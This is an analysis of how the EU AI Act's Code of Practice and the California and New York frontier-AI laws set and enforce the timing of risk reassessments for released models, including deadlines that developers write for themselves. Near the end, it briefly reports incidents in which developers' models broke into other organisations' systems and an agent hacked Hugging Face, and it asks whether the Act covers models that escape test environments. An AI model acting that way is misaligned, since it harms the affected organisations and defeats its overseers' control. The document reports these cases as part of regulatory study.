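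The developer can probably keep offering the model while it reassesses. Giving it time to reassess would make little sense if it had to withdraw the model as soon as a doubt arose. But the Code still bans offering a model with unacceptable risks. The extra time is for investigating a doubt, so a developer that already knows the risks are unacceptable cannot use it to keep offering the model.

### How the developer finds out

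The time allowed starts when the developer becomes aware of a problem, so a developer that never looked for problems could put off reassessing its models for a long time. Measure 3.5 addresses this by requiring "appropriate" monitoring from the day a model goes on the market until the developer retires it. One stated purpose is to show whether a Model Report needs updating.

The Code suggests eleven monitoring methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of what people ask the model, and searches of known malware and online forums. A signatory must take these examples into account but does not have to use them all. If it runs its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model inside those products.

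The AI Office has encouraged developers to use this kind of evidence. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it described how analysing a model's use after deployment can contribute to risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Findings by outside researchers can also be grounds for a new assessment. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This duty does not apply to a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of them. The developer therefore has up to six weeks to start reassessing the model before the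 public learns of the problem, and it would have difficulty claiming later that it didn't know.

Monitoring adds to the assessment before release but does not replace it. The Code requires model evaluations before release for each identified risk, including harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's framework describes many manipulation risks as "best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after deployment, rather than by testing models beforehand. OpenAI may be right that influence campaigns are easier to detect in real use than to simulate, but a developer that relied mainly on monitoring would learn about manipulation after the deadline for assessing it.

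### The six-month interval

Signatories must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for models "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". They must also assess those models again, because Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment whenever the conditions in the first paragraph (the five grounds) and third paragraph (the six-month rule) of Measure 7.6 are met. Measure 7.6 itself requires the updated report to be based on the results of a full assessment.

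The signatory can reuse earlier results that are still valid, as it can before a release. For example, it could keep a March study of whether the model helps novices make a biological weapon if the model's knowledge of biology and its safeguards have not changed. It would still have to identify the risks again and decide whether they remain acceptable. It could not keep using a test merely because the model had passed it before, since the Code calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art. When little has changed, a six-monthly assessment could consist mostly of checking that the earlier evidence is still valid.

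The interval applies only to a company's most capable models. The Code doesn't define how many that can be, although its use of the plural suggests more than one. A small, cheap model will usually fall outside the rule, and so will an old flagship once the company has released clearly better models, even if millions of people still use it. Monitoring continues for those models and the five grounds still apply, but the developer has no fixed deadline for reviewing the whole assessment.

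Three exceptions can also cancel the deadline for a company's best models, but none cancels an update that one of the five grounds requires.

A developer can skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since it last gave the AI Office a report. Because this exception omits the word "materially", even a minor change rules it out. If a developer makes five small improvements between April and August, each too minor to need its own assessment, the exception does not apply and the developer must assess their combined effect.

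The interval is probably most useful for making developers test the combined effect of small changes, which they might otherwise never do. A material change already requires a full assessment before release, and a completely unchanged model is exempt, so the interval mainly affects models with small changes.

How often the exception applies depends on what counts as an affordance. An appendix to the Code lists access to tools and computing power, the degree of human oversight and the number of users under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The number of users is better understood as one of the "other" sources, because it does not alter what the model can do. A developer could then use the exception for a model that had gained users, although a large enough shift in use would fall under the third ground. If the number of users were an affordance, the affordances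 of almost every popular model would change within six months and the exception would rarely apply.

**A more capable model is coming.** A developer can also skip the report if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. The developer then doesn't have to reassess a model just before assessing a better one. But the exception depends on the developer's own forecast of the release date, and the Code doesn't specify how much more capable the new model has to be.

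Suppose a report is due on 1 September and the company plans to release its next flagship model on 20 September, but training problems delay the release until November. The company made its forecast in good faith, and the Code's recitals recognise that business plans submitted to the AI Office may change. But the exception covers a company that "will" release the new model within a month, and this company did not do so. It should treat the September report as overdue once it knows about the delay. Otherwise, a company that kept postponing a release by a few weeks could put off the report indefinitely.

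**The model is similarly safe.** The last exception applies if a model is similarly safe to or safer than a reference model on every risk the developer has identified. The developer has considerable discretion because it chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, though both must meet the Code's criteria.

Together, this exception and the first can leave two models with no scheduled reassessment. Suppose a company releases a second model that is as capable as its flagship and no riskier, and then changes neither. The flagship is exempt because it has not changed, and the second model is exempt because it is similarly safe to the flagship. The company then has to rely on monitoring to discover new risks in either model.

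The Code does not require signatories to tell the AI Office when they use an exception. If no report arrives after six months, the office may not know whether the developer is exempt or late unless it asks. A short notice naming the exception and the reason for using it would solve this problem and take the developer minutes to write.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

After a model's first release, the California Legislature's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text require another transparency report only if the developer deploys "a substantially modified version" of the model. Neither law defines a substantial modification. Both require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report, and New York requires the framework to describe this "in detail".

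This gives developers considerable control over when they must reassess a model. In an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the California Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. One company could reassess a model after any change that might bring it closer to one of the company's danger thresholds, and would probably publish several reports a year for a model it improved often. Another could reassess only after a new training run that used at least a tenth of the original compute, and might publish no new reports until it released a successor.

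However, a developer's definition is probably not final. The duty to publish applies when a version is substantially modified, and the laws do not add "as determined by the developer". California did use similar wording for the internal-use schedule, which is "specified by" the developer. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report for a substantially modified version, although they need not have a framework, so the term must have some meaning independent of any framework. If a large developer doubled a model's score on a test of hacking ability and called the change insubstantial, a court could disagree.

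It is less clear whether giving a released model new tools requires another assessment. The EU Code lists "access to additional tools" as a possible reason for one, and its definition of a model includes versions with different tools. The state laws refer to modifying the model, and their definition of deployment lists "modification" separately from "combination with other software". A developer could argue that connecting an unchanged model to a web browser is a combination, not a modification. The state could reply that the law's purpose is to inform the public about catastrophic risk, and that tools can greatly increase this risk. The developer's argument fits the wording better, unless the developer's own framework counts new tools as a modification.

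Even when a new report is due, the developer may not need a new assessment. If its framework doesn't require more tests after a modification, the developer could summarise the tests it ran before the original release. It would have to make clear that those tests were of the original version, because presenting them as tests of the modified version could break the ban on materially misleading statements.

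Neither law sets a date by which a developer must reassess a released model that it has not changed. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but neither law expressly requires a new assessment after one. The quarterly summaries may mention a released model if the developer's staff also use it, but they cover risks from that internal use, not from customers' use. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic similarly suggests that developers update a system card when they substantially modify a model, but the proposal does not define substantial modification.

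### From March to December 2027

The company in the earlier example releases its flagship model in the EU, California and New York on 1 March 2027. On 1 June, it adds tools that let the model control a web browser and run code on outside servers. It makes no further changes that year. The company judges that the tools could materially undermine its case for acceptable risk, so it runs new tests in May, approves an updated Model Report on Monday 31 May and sends it to the AI Office the next day.

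| Date in 2027 | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 28 May | New evaluations where old results no longer suffice, 20 business days | Whatever tests the company's framework requires |
| 1 June | Full assessment and updated Model Report finished before the tools become available | New transparency report by launch, if the tools make the model "substantially modified" |
| 7 June | Last day to send the AI Office the updated report, five business days after approval | Nothing due |
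| 1 September | Nothing due, because the June update restarted the six months | Nothing due |
| 1 December | Next six-monthly report and full assessment, unless an exception applies | Nothing due |

The table leaves out the summaries on internal use, which continue every three months by default, and the company's lighter-touch evaluations, which continue at its own trigger points. The Code allows the same 15-business-day delay for updates as for a first Model Report, on the same conditions, so the company could send the full June update as late as 28 June.

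The 1 September date would have mattered if the company had sent the AI Office no update since March. Suppose it had decided in May that the new tools were too minor to need an assessment. It could then have launched them on 1 June without one. But because the tools would still have changed the model's affordances, the first exception would not have applied, and a report based on a full assessment would have been due on 1 September. If the May decision had been wrong, the tools would have been in use for three months before the company had to examine them properly. If the company had added no tools and made no other changes since March, the exception would have applied and no report would have been due in September.

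In the actual example, the same exception cancels the 1 December date because the model has not changed since the June update. The exception should still apply if the company had sent its report on 31 May, the day before the tools went live, because the report would already have covered the tools and the exception exists to avoid assessing the same model twice. A very literal reading might not allow this, since the change would have come after the report.

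If the company had made a small change in October, it would need another reason to skip the December report. It could rely on the second exception if it planned to release a more capable model before the end of the month. The similarly-safe exception would probably not help if the company compared the model with its own March version. The company itself considered the new tools a possible threat to its risk justification, so it would have trouble showing that the model with those tools was similarly safe to the same model without them.

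The Code leaves open when the next report is due if the December exception applies and the company then makes a small change on 10 January 2028. By then, more than six months have passed since its last report, and the company can no longer claim that nothing has changed. The report could be due immediately or on the next six-month date, 1 June 2028. An immediate deadline fits the words "at least every six months" more closely, because waiting until June would leave a full year between reports on a model that had changed. A cautious developer would have an updated assessment ready before making even a small change to a model it had last reported on more than six months earlier.

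## Can a developer be held to timing rules it wrote itself, and can it rewrite them?

California and New York both require a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, so a company that promises an assessment every six months and skips one has broken the law. The company can change that promise without either state's approval, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that never names an interval faces much less legal risk, and in their recent texts, Anthropic and OpenAI commit more firmly to when they will report than to when they will test.

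### How a promise becomes a legal duty

California and New York both give legal force to any dates a developer writes into its framework. The California Legislature's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with," and publish its framework, and the New York State Senate's text imposes the same four duties. California's penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and New York also makes a breach punishable.

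The duty has no exception for honest mistakes. Both laws protect statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but that defence applies only to the ban on misleading statements. A company still breaches the duty if it misses its own date because its biology testers were busy with another model. California ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a delay of a few days should bring only a small one.

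Both laws let a developer redact its framework only where necessary, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, and a promise to test every six months would rarely qualify. A redacted timing clause would still bind the developer, because the duty to comply covers the whole framework, including the parts the public can't read.

### What the state could prove

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the case is civil, so the state would have to show that a breach was more likely than not. How hard that is depends on the clause. Imagine two companies that each release a model on 4 January 2027, having finished an assessment the same day. Their frameworks contain these sentences:

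- **Company A:** "We complete a full risk assessment of every deployed frontier model every six months."
- **Company B:** "We reassess deployed frontier models periodically as appropriate."

Neither company assesses its model again until 4 March 2028, fourteen months later.

Company A missed the assessments due on 4 July 2027 and 4 January 2028, and the Attorney General would have to prove little more than that. The public documents need not give assessment dates, so the state would need internal records or a witness, but it would not need an expert on AI risk. The company could not defend itself by showing that the model was safe.

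Company A's lawyers would look for ambiguity in the remaining words. The sentence doesn't specify whether the six months run from the start or the end of the previous assessment. It also doesn't define a full assessment, so the company might present a set of automated tests from August as one. Better drafting could settle both points.

The case against Company B would be much harder to win, because the Attorney General would have to show that a new assessment became appropriate at some point in those fourteen months, and the framework contains no test for that. The state could point to the EU Code's six-month interval, to what competitors do, or to improvements in the model. The company would reply that it had monitored the model and seen no reason for a full assessment. If a court found both positions reasonable, the state would lose.

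Company B's sentence still has some force. "Periodically" implies that the company will reassess at some point, so it would have trouble defending itself if it never did. The state would also have a decent case if it found an internal message in which the safety team called a new assessment overdue and a manager refused to pay for one. But that case depends on the company's own records, and a company with no schedule is less likely to create such a record.

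### A real missed deadline

Anthropic has already broken a precise timing rule. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. It said the extra days had let its teams improve the tests. The new policy clarified what Anthropic called an "ambiguous definition of the evaluation interval" and lengthened the interval to six months.

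The same review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one risk area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It drew two lessons, that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies and that it had to track compliance better.

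If Anthropic had made that promise in a framework covered by SB 53, the three days would have been a breach, and the Attorney General could have proved it from the company's own website. The penalty would presumably have been small. But the law only bars a developer from making misleading statements about its compliance, and does not require it to announce a breach. A company in Anthropic's position today could keep quiet to avoid giving the state this evidence, and its lawyers might well advise it to.

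### Does the law reward vague drafting?

A lawyer drafting a large developer's framework would see the difference between Companies A and B. A firm interval creates a duty that the state can enforce, while a vague one may describe the same practice with far less legal exposure. Neither state offers any benefit for using the firmer text.

These laws are only one reason for the vagueness in current frameworks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped their numerical triggers in early 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic loosened its interval when a breach risked only embarrassment. Companies evidently dislike fixed dates for other reasons too, such as the quality of their tests.

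A firm clause can also benefit the company. If Company A assesses its models every six months, it can prove its compliance with a few dated records, while Company B can never be sure what a court would consider appropriate. A firm clause adds little burden for a company that already intends to test twice a year, especially if it includes a way to handle delays. The company could promise an assessment every six months "unless the head of safety records a reason for a delay of up to 30 days". That would let it wait for a better test, but the Attorney General could still prove a breach.

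SB 53 was meant to discourage vague drafting mainly through publicity. A California Assembly committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Anyone can compare published frameworks and see which ones set an assessment interval, which puts some pressure on companies that want to look careful. Publication is much less useful for finding out whether a company keeps its promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

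The ban on misleading statements does not require a developer to be specific. Company B's sentence is vague but probably true. The ban matters more when a company claims to do more than it does. It covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Company B's chief executive falsely told an interviewer that the company reassessed its models every quarter, that statement could break the law even though the framework contains no such promise. Anthropic states on its page of voluntary commitments that it conducts "thorough testing" before releasing new models. A company that published such a sentence and then stopped testing would take a legal risk, at least if the tests it dropped concerned catastrophic risks.

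The ban also covers what a developer says about its own compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" after a watchdog accused it of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. A materially false denial could be a second violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's demand for a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic is the most direct check on vagueness, but it has a gap. The requirement applies to the ten topics on the statute's list, and none of them is how often to test. Three topics come close:

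- reviewing assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- deciding when a model is modified enough to need a new transparency report
- assessing and managing risks from internal use

A detailed account of any of these should include when the developer acts, and "We assess internal use as appropriate" gives almost no detail. But the list doesn't include reassessing a released model that has not changed, so Company B could argue that its sentence goes further than New York requires. The words "in detail" might therefore not help the state much in the fourteen-month example.

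The EU Code adds another check for developers that have signed it, because they must describe and justify their trigger points to the AI Office. This could indirectly help New York, since a developer that has already written a testing schedule for the AI Office would find it awkward to argue that "from time to time" is as much detail as it can give New York.

A fixed minimum interval in the statute would address the incentive more directly, since no company could gain by leaving the number out. The Anthropic policy proposal that suggests risk reports every six months works this way. Each developer would have to follow a framework it wrote itself, but the reporting interval would be the same for everyone and no developer could change it.

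### Which document binds the developer?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document for the law and another for their own policy. Anthropic's legal document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, and it calls its separate Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's legal document is its Frontier Governance Framework, while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its own approach to severe risks. When OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as "the foundation" of that approach, including practices beyond what the law requires.

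This arrangement lets a company leave an ambitious promise out of the document that the state can enforce. If the Responsible Scaling Policy sets a deadline that the compliance framework does not repeat, missing that deadline probably does not breach SB 53.

The Attorney General could contest this. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies fit that description fairly well. But the law requires "a" framework and penalises a developer for breaching its "own" one, which suggests a single document. Anthropic also states in a footnote that its policy does not use any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. A court would probably accept the company's choice of document if that document covers everything on the statute's list.

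OpenAI has separated its two documents less clearly. Its Frontier Governance Framework says that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. The state could argue that this makes at least the appendix part of the legal framework.

The choice matters because companies do act on their voluntary policies. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on tests from the previous few days and the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards for a model at the critical level "even during the development", whatever the plans for release. SB 53 may not cover the document that contains this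 early and demanding trigger.

Using one legal document for several jurisdictions can expose a developer to more enforcement. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, so it includes timing clauses that OpenAI wrote for the EU. If OpenAI failed to follow one of them, California's Attorney General could argue that the company had breached "its own frontier AI framework", even though SB 53 itself contains no such rule. OpenAI could answer that those clauses apply only to models subject to the AI Act, but that would not help it much with a flagship model that it sells in both the EU and California.

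### How a developer can change its rules

Both states require a large frontier developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. The developer may review the text and change nothing. If it makes a material modification at any time, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The laws set no standard for the justification, so "our competitors test less often" would meet the requirement, although publishing that reason might draw criticism.

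New York's office can refuse a slower schedule for internal-use summaries, but it cannot similarly refuse changes to the developer's framework. A developer could edit its framework to assess internal use yearly instead of quarterly. It would then have less to report in the summaries, even if the office refused to let it file them less often.

The 30 days also create a timing problem. Company A has an assessment due on 4 July 2027. On 25 June it changes "every six months" to "every year", and it publishes the new version on 25 July, the last day allowed. On 4 July it does nothing. It is unclear whether it has broken the law:

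- The company would argue that the new text already applied on 4 July. The statutes give it 30 days to publish a modification it has already made, which implies that a modification can take effect before the public sees it.
- The state would answer that the duties to comply with a framework and to publish it concern the same document, so the published version applies until the company replaces it. Otherwise a company could excuse a missed deadline with a document that nobody outside had seen.

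The state's reading fits the purpose of the laws better, which matters more in California because SB 53 must be liberally construed. But the company's reading is at least plausible. From 25 June to 25 July, the company's website would also display a six-month promise that it no longer intended to keep, which might be a misleading statement about how it implements its framework. The safe course is to publish the change before relying on it.

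An amendment cannot undo an earlier breach. If Company A changed the interval on 10 July, it would already have missed the 4 July deadline.

It is also unclear which changes are material. Doubling the interval between assessments must be a material change. Changing "every six months" to "approximately every six months" is a small edit, but it would make a delay of several weeks much harder to punish. A company that considered the edit immaterial would not have to justify it.

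### Amendments under the Code

The EU Code gives signatories a similar freedom to amend, with more conditions.

| Point | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months from placing the model on the market, or sooner on stated grounds |
| What the review covers | Not specified | Whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it |
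| Record of a change | New text and a justification, for material modifications | Changelog with reasons, version number and date, for any update |
| Who sees the change | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of confirmation |
| Approval by a regulator | None | None |

A signatory must review its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The European Commission's text gives three examples: a change in how the signatory develops models that could make risks unacceptable, a serious incident or near miss that points to unacceptable risk, and a material change in the risks themselves, such as a safeguard that has stopped working well. A signatory that had missed several of its trigger points would also have grounds for an early review,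 since its adherence would be in doubt.

The review of adequacy must cover the next 12 months. For example, if a company expects most of its progress in that time to come from fine-tuning, it should notice that a trigger based on pre-training compute will stop being useful. In the review of adherence, the company must list every case since the last review in which it did not follow its framework, give the reasons, and plan how to prevent further cases if they are likely.

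In theory, this review is a much better safeguard than anything in the state laws, because it makes the company look for its own missed deadlines. However, the Code's notification rule covers the framework and its updates and does not mention the review. The review could also create legal risk for a company that uses one framework for the EU and California, because an honest list of breaches would give California's Attorney General most of a case if the state ever obtained it. A company can lower that risk by keeping separate documents or by writing clauses that are hard to breach.

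Weakening a rule by amending the framework is also harder under the Code than in California. Suppose a signatory wants to run its lighter-touch evaluations at every tenfold increase in training compute instead of every fourfold increase. It needs no permission, but it must justify the new trigger, keep the framework at least state of the art, and give the AI Office the new text within about a week. In California, the same company would only have to publish its reasons within 30 days. The change takes effect under the Code whether or not the AI Office objects, so the Code is stricter in practice only if the Office reads the changelog and objects.

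### Reviewing a framework does not test a model

These yearly reviews cover the developer's framework and, under the Code, its record of following that framework. The developer does not have to test any model as part of the review. A company in California could meet the yearly requirement by rereading its framework in January and changing two sentences, even if it had not tested its released models since the previous spring. Likewise, a full assessment of a model does not count as a review of the framework.

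If "at least once per year" refers to calendar years, a company could also leave almost two years between reviews of its framework, for example by holding one in January 2027 and the next in December 2028. OpenAI rules out such a gap by promising a review at least once every 12 months, counted from the dates on which SB 53 and the Code took effect. Its first review for SB 53 is due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI will present material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

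### What recent frameworks promise

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July, publishing five versions in less than five months. The first four versions had taken 20 months. Version 3 dropped the numerical triggers for a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic now promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report must cover the risks of all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, with evaluation results for each.

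Two further clauses cover the time between reports. Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It will also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met, and the 30 days start only once it has decided.

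The policy is therefore stricter about publication and looser about testing. Outsiders can easily see whether two reports are more than six months apart, but the policy no longer has a numerical trigger for new tests. A report could repeat old results for an old model. Version 3.4 also lets a report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on 31 March 2027 described the situation on 1 March, a model released on 2 March might first appear in a report at the end of September, almost seven months later. The model would have a system card from its release, and a separate analysis if Anthropic thought it significantly more capable. The company introduced the 30-day allowance to avoid having to add very recent changes at short notice, which is much the same reason it gave for its longer interval in 2024.

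Zvi Mowshowitz, in the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is a fair description of its safety roadmap, since Anthropic says only that missing the roadmap's goals would "reflect poorly" on it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The six-month limit on risk reports, by contrast, is a clear promise with a date that anyone can check. Version 3.4 also keeps the yearly outside review and the board's approval of amendments from the 2025 policy. But all of these terms are in the voluntary document. In announcing its compliance framework, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but a developer can still abandon them openly.

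OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contained no interval. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 contains one and is firmer in that sense, but several of its clauses are weaker than the Code's.

| Point | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, for the most capable models | Full assessment and updated Model Report | OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report |
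| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Exception for a coming model | A more capable model will be on the market in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release one in less than a month |
| Lighter-touch evaluations | At appropriate trigger points, throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" conduct them at such points |

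The difference in the second row could matter if OpenAI gave its flagship model access to new tools without retraining it. The model's affordances would change, but its measured capabilities might not. The Code would then require a new assessment within six months of the last report, while OpenAI's own text would not require an update. As a signatory, OpenAI would still be committed to the Code's version. In California, only OpenAI's own wording counts, so it could skip the new assessment without breaking its promise.

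OpenAI names two triggers for lighter-touch evaluations: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. Both are sensible, but OpenAI says only that the triggers "may include" them, and neither would clearly require a test during a long training run. That would be little detail for a signatory's framework, but the public document is a summary, and the version for the AI Office may be more specific. California's Attorney General would have only the summary to enforce, and would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise that it "may from time to time" do something.

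Google DeepMind had moved to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework by December 2025. METR found a clause on the timing or frequency of evaluations in it, and version 2.0 had one too. This doesn't show that the commitment is as firm as before, because a company could weaken its clause considerably and stay on METR's list.

xAI's framework, one of the three without such a clause, outlines procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage and improve safety, as METR quotes it. A developer with no timing clause cannot break one, so the duty to comply with its own framework places no limit on when it tests. The state would have to argue that the framework fails to cover the required topics, which would be easier in New York.

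For companies that want firmer clauses, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample text for the Code and SB 53. It is an illustration, and METR does not present it as state of the art. Its fictional developer runs lighter-touch evaluations "at each two-fold increase in effective compute", after each phase of post-training, and before giving a model new tools or new teams access to it. The developer also repeats the full assessment of its best models every six months, subject to the Code's exceptions.

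In the earlier example of a five-month run from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, the twofold trigger alone would produce six tests before the end of training if the company's methods stayed the same, though four would come in the first 23 days. The post-training trigger would fill some of the gap that follows. An outsider with access to the company's records could check each of these dates. But even this text joins its triggers with "and/or", which a developer could read as permission to choose among them. A company that copied the clause and meant to be bound by all of it should change "and/or" to "and".

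## Who can challenge a developer's timing, and what has happened so far?

Only public authorities can enforce the three instruments directly. In the EU, the AI Office judges whether a signatory's trigger points are "appropriate", and the EU's courts can review its decisions. In California and New York, the Attorney General has to sue, and a court decides what is "reasonable". As of early December 2026, no public record shows any of these authorities penalising a developer for assessing a model too late or too rarely. California has sued OpenAI over how it ran its tests, but under older laws.

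### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. Four articles of the AI Act set out its powers:

- **Article 91:** it can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk.
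- **Article 93:** it can request measures from the developer, and in serious cases restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 3% limit exceeds the fixed €15 million limit once a developer's turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

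If a signatory tested a model only at the end of training and called that schedule appropriate, the AI Office could request its framework and test records under Article 91. If the Commission disagreed with the schedule, it could find that the company had breached its Article 55 duty to assess risks from development, and fine it if the breach was intentional or negligent. The company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code, but Article 101 requires it to consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount of a fine.

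The Commission can punish a developer for a bad assessment schedule more easily than it can impose a better one. Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but does not mention Article 55 in that provision. For systemic risks, the Commission can request mitigation measures only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A plan that merely appears to schedule too few assessments would not meet that test.

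A negotiated schedule is more likely. Under Article 93, a developer in talks with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If binding commitments included monthly tests, the Commission could fine the developer for missing one.

### What the AI Office has done so far

In its requests for information of 24 August, the AI Office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who knows that a test was late can therefore report it directly to the office, which can demand the records.

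On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 developers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency. Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

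In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the EU AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Virkkunen did not mention assessment dates, though a thorough answer about external evaluation would probably include some.

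It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape a test environment. The agent that hacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released. Article 2(8) excludes development activity before a model goes on the market. If the Commission accepts a broad reading of that exclusion, it will have little say over when developers test a model during training.

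The Commission's only public steps so far have been to ask questions and warn companies. That is a natural start four months after it gained its powers, because under Article 92 it is generally expected to request information before evaluating a model's compliance.

### The two Attorneys General

California and New York rely on lawsuits, and their maximum penalties are much lower than the EU's. *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets New York's penalties.

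| Point | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can make general rules | Nobody, short of a new law | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Fines without a lawsuit | None | $1,000 a day, for problems with the disclosure statement |

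In the earlier example, Company A promised a full assessment every six months and missed two in a row. If a court treated each missed assessment as a separate violation, the company would face penalties of at most $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. A large developer could easily afford that, although the bad publicity might hurt it more.

Neither law sets a daily penalty for a late assessment. A developer that is a year late has committed the same number of violations as one that is a month late, and the state would have to argue that the longer delay was more severe. New York does charge a daily fine for a missing disclosure statement, which lists owners and contact details. Its office can impose that fine itself after a hearing, but it cannot do so for late assessments.

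The Attorney General also has to discover the breach. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to verify companies' claims. That power is fairly weak for assessment dates. The state receives confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, but SB 53 does not provide for inspectors who could compare a company's test logs with its framework.

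Employees can fill some of this gap. California's law protects certain staff who report violations to the Attorney General. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so employees there would have to rely on general employment law. The public will be able to report critical safety incidents through a channel that the New York office will set up, but a missed test does not count as such an incident.

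New York needs no lawsuit to block an unreasonable schedule for internal-use summaries, because its office has to agree to any slower one first.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known public complaint under SB 53 concerns safeguards rather than timing, but it shows how a dispute over a developer's wording in its safety framework can unfold. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The coding model was the first that OpenAI classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk.

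OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was not ambiguous.

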